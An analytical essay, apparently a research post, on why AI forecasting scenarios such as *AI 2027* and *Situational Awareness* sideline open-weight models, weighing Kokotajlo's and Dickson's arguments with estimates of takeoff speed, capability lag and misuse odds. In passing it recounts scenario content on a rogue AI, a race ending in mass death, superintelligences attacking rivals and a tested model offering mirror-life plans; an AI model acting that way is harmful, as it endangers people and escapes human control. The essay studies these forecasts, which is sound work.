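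In every one of these stories where strong open models survive, progress is slow or something terrible happens, and often both. None of the stories combines rapid progress, open models a few months behind and no catastrophe from them, which was the situation in December 2026. Laine's vignette does combine them, and he wrote it five months before the Centre published its set.

The 2026 update is the most surprising case. In it, GO-Science put the gap between closed and open models at about three months and noted that the gap had shrunk despite rapid progress. Yet it gave "Open Frontier" a capability score of 1, while the story it replaced, "AI 'Wild West'", had a 3. GO-Science also dropped "Unpredictable Advanced AI", the only story in its first set with top scores for both capability and access, saying it overlapped with another story, and moved some of its themes to "Take-Off". Moonshot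 announced Kimi K3 a month after the update.

GO-Science's reasoning that a six-month lag matters less when progress is slow is better than this suggests. METR's task length doubled about every three months between March 2024 and February 2026. At that rate, an open model three months behind can handle tasks half as long as the best closed model can. If the length doubled every six months, the same would be true of an open model six months behind. The lag can therefore halve while the gap in ability stays the same, which fits SemiAnalysis's finding that open models are still two to four releases behind.

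Open developers may therefore need a slowdown to catch up with the frontier, as GO-Science's experts assumed, but they can stay within a few months of it without one by learning from each new closed model and from published research. That is close enough for most of what open models do in these stories, from running on a ministry's own computers to helping criminals.

The link between openness and disaster is harder to judge, because the worst events in the scenarios are set in 2027 or later. The British cyber agency's warning of November 2026 somewhat resembles the start of the hacking wave in "Plateau". In both, familiar attacks become cheaper and more frequent. But some of the attackers in the agency's warning were using closed models, so a ban like the one in the Centre's story would not have stopped them.

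## Why most vignettes left open models in the background

Vignettes rarely include reasons for what they leave out, but Daniel Kokotajlo explained some of the omissions in *AI 2027* in the comments under Andrew Dickson's post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t...* (2025). The post criticises *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness* and Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*.

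Dickson admired all three but complained that they present the next few years as a struggle between or inside one or two leading companies and governments, although capable open models already existed. He wanted writers who left open models out to explain what had happened to them, for example by describing a worldwide ban and how governments enforced it. He didn't want open models to become the main storyline.

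He expected open models to cause trouble even if they stayed a year behind, because nobody can control who uses them. Countries such as North Korea and Iran may never train a frontier model, but they could combine a slightly older one with the soldiers and hackers they already have. A slowdown at the leading labs might make this worse by delaying a superintelligence able to police everyone else.

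Dickson overlooked the brief mention of an open-weight model in *AI 2027*, and his main example of a committed publisher was Meta, which soon lost its lead. Neither mistake weakens his argument much, because *AI 2027* never returns to its open model and Chinese companies took Meta's place.

Kokotajlo made five points in reply:

- Through 2027, open models are too weak to create a dangerous virus on their own, and few groups want help making one.
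- During an intelligence explosion, a one-year lag "is so long that it means irrelevance".
- If terrorists did use an open model, an "army of superintelligences" would probably find them, or limit the harm if it didn't.
- Some minor lab might publish an equivalent of the story's February 2027 model in 2028, but the obvious risks meant that this was "not at all guaranteed".
- The authors had very little space.

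He said more than once that he was not confident, and that the team had thought about open models only "a little bit". He was also answering a critic after publication, so some of these reasons may have occurred to him later.

### A year's lag in an intelligence explosion

The claim about irrelevance can be worked out from the scenario's own numbers. *AI 2027* estimates how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI help than it would without. By June 2027 the figure is ten, so the company makes almost a year of algorithmic progress every month. Better algorithms account for only about half of ordinary AI progress, however. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual speed. If m is the speed of algorithmic progress, the speed of total progress is

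(m + 1) ÷ 2

For June 2027 this gives 5.5, which *AI 2027* rounds to about five. A lag of twelve months then equals

12 months × 5 = 60 months

or five years of ordinary progress. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, so five years is slightly more than the whole distance between them.

| Date in the story | Algorithmic progress | Total progress | Ordinary progress in a 12-month lag, if the speed lasts a year |
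|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times normal | 1.25 times | 15 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 | 2 years |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 years |
| August 2027 | 25 | 13 | 13 years |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 | 25.5 years |

The last column exaggerates the gap, because no speed lasts a year in the story. In June 2027 a model that is twelve months behind has missed mostly slow months. A fairer method adds up the months, keeping each speed until *AI 2027* gives a new one. For the twelve months to the end of September 2027, average algorithmic progress is

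(3 × 1.5 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 10 + 25 + 50) ÷ 12 ≈ 9.8 times normal

and total progress is about 5.4 times normal. The same sum for the twelve months to the end of June gives only about two. A year's lag therefore reaches five ordinary years in September, three months later than the simple multiplication suggests.

Kokotajlo's argument is strong for the last months of 2027 but very weak for 2026. In early 2026, a one-year lag equals only 15 months of ordinary progress, which is too little to make open models irrelevant, and most estimates of the real lag in 2026 are between two and ten months. The intelligence explosion therefore can't explain why open models get only part of a sentence in the story's account of 2026.

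The real world had not reached this part of the story by December 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. At that rate, the world would reach the scenario's June 2027 speed between about September 2027 and May 2028.

Dickson doubted that an intelligence explosion would make laggards irrelevant and asked for a survey or a research paper. Kokotajlo referred him to the scenario's research on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them, and said he wouldn't trust a survey because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the subject.

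But *AI 2027* itself is quite uncertain about the speed of takeoff. In its scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027, but it considers a pace up to five times slower or faster plausible. At the slowest pace, this would take five years, and a model one year behind would lack only about a fifth of that progress. Open models would matter a good deal in that case.

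### Last year's frontier model

Dickson's main answer was that a model's danger depends on what it can do, however far ahead the best models are. In the slowdown ending, testers in February 2028 ask a model called Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do. It offers plans for making and releasing mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models lagged by one year, anyone could download a model with the same ability in February 2029. Dickson asked how a rogue AI could be so frightening in 2027 and not worth mentioning in 2028, when the public would have access to an equally capable model.

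Open models can matter even when they lag. OpenBrain has little reason to fear a competitor that uses last year's model, but a virus designed with that model is as deadly as it would have been a year earlier.

However, Dickson assumes that the lag stays at one year, which would require open developers to speed up as much as OpenBrain, only later. If they kept progressing at the ordinary speed, a developer one year behind in September 2027 would need another 5.4 years to match that month's best model. That would be early 2033, by which time almost everyone is dead in the race ending.

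Open developers might keep up by using their own models as researchers, as OpenBrain does. They would have equally good models a year later, but probably far fewer chips. Even with 20% of the world's computing power in August 2027, OpenBrain doesn't have enough for experiments, which limits its research.

*AI 2027* does show large competitors keeping up for a while. In July 2027, other American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. If one of them published its weights, open models would be only about six months behind OpenBrain in the middle of the intelligence explosion. The story doesn't say whether any of them does.

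A reader in the same thread suggested a cheaper way to keep up, since reasoning had turned out to be surprisingly easy to copy. For about $4,500, researchers had fine-tuned a tiny open model, DeepScaleR, to compete with frontier models at high-school mathematics, although it was terrible at everything else. If the next breakthrough were as cheap, small labs could copy it without OpenBrain's chips, and governments couldn't stop them by watching large data centres. Months later the same reader said they couldn't judge the prediction, because companies no longer revealed whether their gains came from bigger models or better training.

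### Defenders and attackers

Kokotajlo also expected superintelligences to protect people from open models. He thought that, with access to American intelligence data, they would probably discover a terrorist group before it could finish a weapon. He added that in the race ending they would realistically attack any rival that posed a real threat, though probably no rival would pose one.

Dickson returned to this defence in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026). He had asked several researchers and other prominent thinkers why they left open models out of their forecasts. By far the most common answer was that closed models would be so far ahead when it mattered that their owners could easily deal with any threat.

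He objected that this would require worldwide surveillance with military enforcement by about 2028. If *AI 2027* assumed such a system, the story should have included it. He also doubted that one country could impose it on the rest of the world, however good its technology.

His best objection was that models were already close to helping people make biological weapons in February 2026, but no army of superintelligences existed. *AI 2027* has a similar gap between the two. An open equivalent of Agent-1, which could help terrorists, might be available by about the end of 2026, but superintelligence arrives only in December 2027. The world would then have dangerous open models and no superhuman defenders for roughly a year, and Kokotajlo's case for that year depends on the models being weak and few people wanting to misuse them.

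Dickson offered some evidence that the models were not so weak. On a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, against 60% for human experts. Other researchers found that the best closed models outperformed virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. *AI 2027* described the open-weight R1 as competitive with o1. But knowing the answers to test questions is much easier than making a virus, and R1's general scores don't show how good it was at biology. The evidence supports Kokotajlo's concession that open models could give humans some help, but doesn't refute his claim that they couldn't do the whole job.

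Kokotajlo called the number of willing attackers a crux. He said he would be much more concerned if Dickson could name, say, ten groups that would love to build such a virus and lacked only the knowledge a language model could supply. He also wanted evidence that expertise had been the obstacle, and that no group in the past decade or two had both the skill and the motive.

Dickson did not provide a list. In his second article he quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who worries more about disturbed individuals than about organised groups. Individuals are harder to count in advance and to watch.

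The number of attackers also determines how good the defence has to be. Suppose that defenders stop each attempt with probability d, and that attempts are independent. With N attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − d^N

If defenders stop 90% of attempts, a single attacker has a 10% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of ten attackers succeeds is 65%. To bring that down to 10%, the defenders would have to stop 99% of attempts. Even then, if there were a hundred attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 63%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Kokotajlo could reasonably ignore open models if almost nobody wants to attack, and why Dickson could not if many people do.

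Even an attack that most people survived could change the plot. One commenter thought governments could contain a deadly virus, but pointed out that it would still have a huge effect on AI policy if people knew an open model had helped design it.

Dickson's other example, assassinating politicians by drone, was much weaker. Kokotajlo replied that an assassin would simply fly the drone, and that one who needed AI would use a tiny image-recognition model, not a large language model.

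### Stated and inferred reasons

Kokotajlo's replies concern only *AI 2027*, so they need testing against other vignettes. Explanations that occur to readers but that no author has given need the same testing. The table compares both sets of explanations across the three best-known vignettes.

| Explanation | Origin | *What 2026 looks like* | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
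| An intelligence explosion makes a lag irrelevant | Stated by Kokotajlo | Doesn't fit: no explosion | Fits partly | Fits from late 2027 |
| Little space | Stated by Kokotajlo | Fits partly | Doesn't fit | Fits poorly |
| Open models fall behind, or releases end | Stated by Aschenbrenner; suggested by Kokotajlo | No evidence | Fits well | Fits partly |
| A story needs few actors | Inferred | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit: mostly argument | Fits partly |
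| Chinese companies appear as state rivals | Inferred | Fits poorly | Fits partly | Fits well for Chinese releases |
| The authors came from closed labs | Inferred | Doesn't fit | Possible | Possible for one author of five |
| The authors extrapolated abilities | Inferred | Fits well | Fits partly | Fits well up to 2026 |

An intelligence explosion does not explain Kokotajlo's silence about open models in 2021. His essay said that AI would not raise economic growth by 2026, as he reminded Collier in their 2026 interview. Progress in that story is never fast enough to make a year-old model irrelevant.

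However, comparisons with slower stories support his explanation of *AI 2027*. Open models matter more in the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) scenario where progress stalls, and in Laine's story, where no lab gains a decisive lead. One commenter on Dickson's post generalized that when superintelligence arrives quickly, AI remains a service from a few big companies, with open source in the background.

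### Space and a small cast

*AI 2027* had enough space to say more about open models. It has long footnotes and expandable boxes, one of which explains how many servers the Chinese spies use and how fast they copy the files. It could have said in one sentence that developers stopped publishing dangerous models. In "Arms race", the Centre for Future Generations ends Chinese releases in a few words.

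The argument fits short pieces better. Young's page-long vignette never mentions open models, but Ruby's, also fairly short, has propagandists using versions of LLaMA. What authors include when space is limited still shows what they thought was important.

A writer might also leave out open models because thousands of unconnected users make poor characters. *AI 2027* simplifies its cast to one leading American company and one leading Chinese company.

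Stories about open models can have characters too. In "Plateau", the publisher OmniAI has to decide how to release a dangerous model. In Laine's story, Chinese officials debate whether DeepSeek should continue publishing. *What 2026 looks like* has several companies, governments and political movements, so a small cast can't explain why it doesn't mention open models.

The small cast of *AI 2027* also reflected what Kokotajlo expected to happen. Soon after it came out, he told Luisa Rodriguez that there might be only one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. About ten minds would then "get to decide almost everything". If he is right, a story about those companies leaves out little that affects the ending. The forecast depends on the leaders staying far ahead, so it too follows from a fast takeoff.

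### China as a rival state

Dickson noticed that the scenarios focus on an arms race between countries or on the leading labs' attempts to control their own models. An arms race makes openness easy to overlook because a government that hopes to win would want to keep its best models secret. In *AI 2027*, for example, the Chinese state collects researchers, chips and weights in a single secure project.

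This explains the missing Chinese releases well, but not why no American company publishes a notable model in the story after early 2026, or why nobody outside OpenBrain builds anything important on an open model.

Writers who depict rivalry between states do not always have those states keep their models secret. In Laine's vignette, the Chinese government encourages open releases so that other countries will depend on Chinese models.

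Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* (2026) also counts worldwide use as part of winning. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, democracies have a commanding lead in model intelligence, adoption and worldwide distribution. In the other, the Chinese Communist Party is competitive close to the frontier. To secure the lead, Anthropic wants tighter controls on computing power and measures against distillation. Chinese open releases had been spreading for more than a year by then, but Anthropic still described Chinese AI mainly as a contest between political systems.

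### Secrecy and the end of releases

Aschenbrenner's stated reason is the clearest because it appears in *Situational Awareness* itself. He gave open models little attention because he expected them to fall behind without the leading labs' secrets. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* treats that forecast as his clearest miss.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, thought an open equivalent of the February 2027 model might appear in 2028. He doubted that anyone would publish something so obviously dangerous, but he didn't assume that all releases would end.

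Events in 2026 give this doubt some support. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some Trump administration officials suggested they would soon restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and the industry campaigned against the idea. China proposed export controls of its own in October. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max private in November, though Moonshot published a stronger model that month.

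Not every vignette needs strong open releases in 2028. But a story in which they end has to include someone's decision to end them, which could affect much else. For example, the United States might have to persuade China to stop publishing models, or block downloads from abroad. Dickson was asking for this kind of explanation.

### Authors from closed labs

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI before publishing their best-known scenarios, and *AI 2027* lists experience there among its sources. People who have worked at a closed lab may overestimate how much its secrets are worth, or pay less attention to developers elsewhere.

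The dates count against this explanation. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in 2021 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and OpenAI hired him about a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten. He had already left published weights out of a story before he joined a closed lab, so his time there could have strengthened the habit but not started it.

*AI 2027* also had four authors besides him. Its short biographies describe them as a forecaster, a safety researcher who founded a policy organisation, a Harvard student and a blogger, and mention no jobs at closed labs.

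The explanation is more plausible for Aschenbrenner, because his forecast depended on the value of secrets he may have seen while working at OpenAI. But that experience could have helped him as well as misled him, since he was right about the importance of reinforcement learning.

Amodei, who runs a closed lab, is another possible example. His essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026) describes the dangers of powerful AI and proposes defences against them. Dickson found that it never mentions open models in almost 20,000 words, although many of its defences, such as filtering dangerous answers and banning users, work only if a company controls access to the weights. A person whose job is to protect a closed model may well think of such measures first. But independent writers left out open models too, so we can't conclude that his job caused the omission.

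### Extrapolating what models can do

Kokotajlo's method suggests an explanation that neither he nor Dickson proposed. He told Collier that in 2021 he thought about existing technology and asked what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text could become a chatbot, a chatbot could learn to reason in writing, and several such models could work together as agents. *AI 2027* likewise bases its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores.

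This method is good at predicting what the best model will be able to do, but it doesn't predict whether a company will release that model's weights. That depends on how the company hopes to make money, what its competitors do and what its government allows.

In the same interview, Kokotajlo also admitted that he should have done more "napkin math about the business side". He had expected AI assistants to play video games with people, but processing all those images turned out to be very expensive and would have brought in little extra revenue. Similar math might have led him to consider open weights in 2021. A company that trails the leader can earn little by selling a slightly worse model, but it can win users and damage its rival by giving the model away.

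Laine did ask such questions, about OpenAI's business and the Chinese government's interests, and his story includes much more about open models.

This explanation is only an inference, but it fits the 2021 essay and the early part of *AI 2027*, where an intelligence explosion can't be the reason. It fits Aschenbrenner less well, because he considered the business of publishing and reached the wrong conclusion. After the middle of 2027, Kokotajlo's own explanation is more convincing, as long as takeoff is as fast as he expected.

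### Kokotajlo's position in 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presented a recommendation as a story. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Two of the plan's principles are to make AI research public and to let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders.

This is consistent with Kokotajlo's earlier dismissal of developers who were a year behind, because the plan also forbids intelligence explosions, and he expected such developers to be irrelevant only during an explosion. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he said that others will naturally catch up if research is public and nobody runs an intelligence explosion. This consistency is further evidence that takeoff speed was his main reason for leaving open models out.

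Publishing research is also different from publishing weights. The plan requires openness about model designs, training methods and safety techniques. Anyone could study these, but most people would lack the chips to train a frontier model.

A reader in the comments on *AI 2040* considered even that too dangerous, because somebody might use the published ideas to build a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and could limit the harm. Another reader thought the danger was small, estimating that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power.

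He seems to have moved closer to Dickson on defence, though this is at most a partial change of mind and isn't specifically about open weights. In 2025 he wrote that superintelligences would know how to stop mirror life, or at least how to keep people safe from it. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the 2026 interview, he considers misuse by weak actors mostly manageable, except for bioweapons, where attackers may have the advantage. The two statements are compatible because the first assumed a world that already had an army of superintelligences. He still ranks misuse as the least worrying of five major problems with superintelligence.

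He also said in 2026 that the United States should regulate its own companies first, because Chinese progress largely follows American progress and would slow down too. If he is right, faster American progress should also speed up the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models, and the lag might stay short for longer than he assumed in 2025. But those companies would need American models they can learn from. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, so its competitors can't buy access to the model and learn from it.
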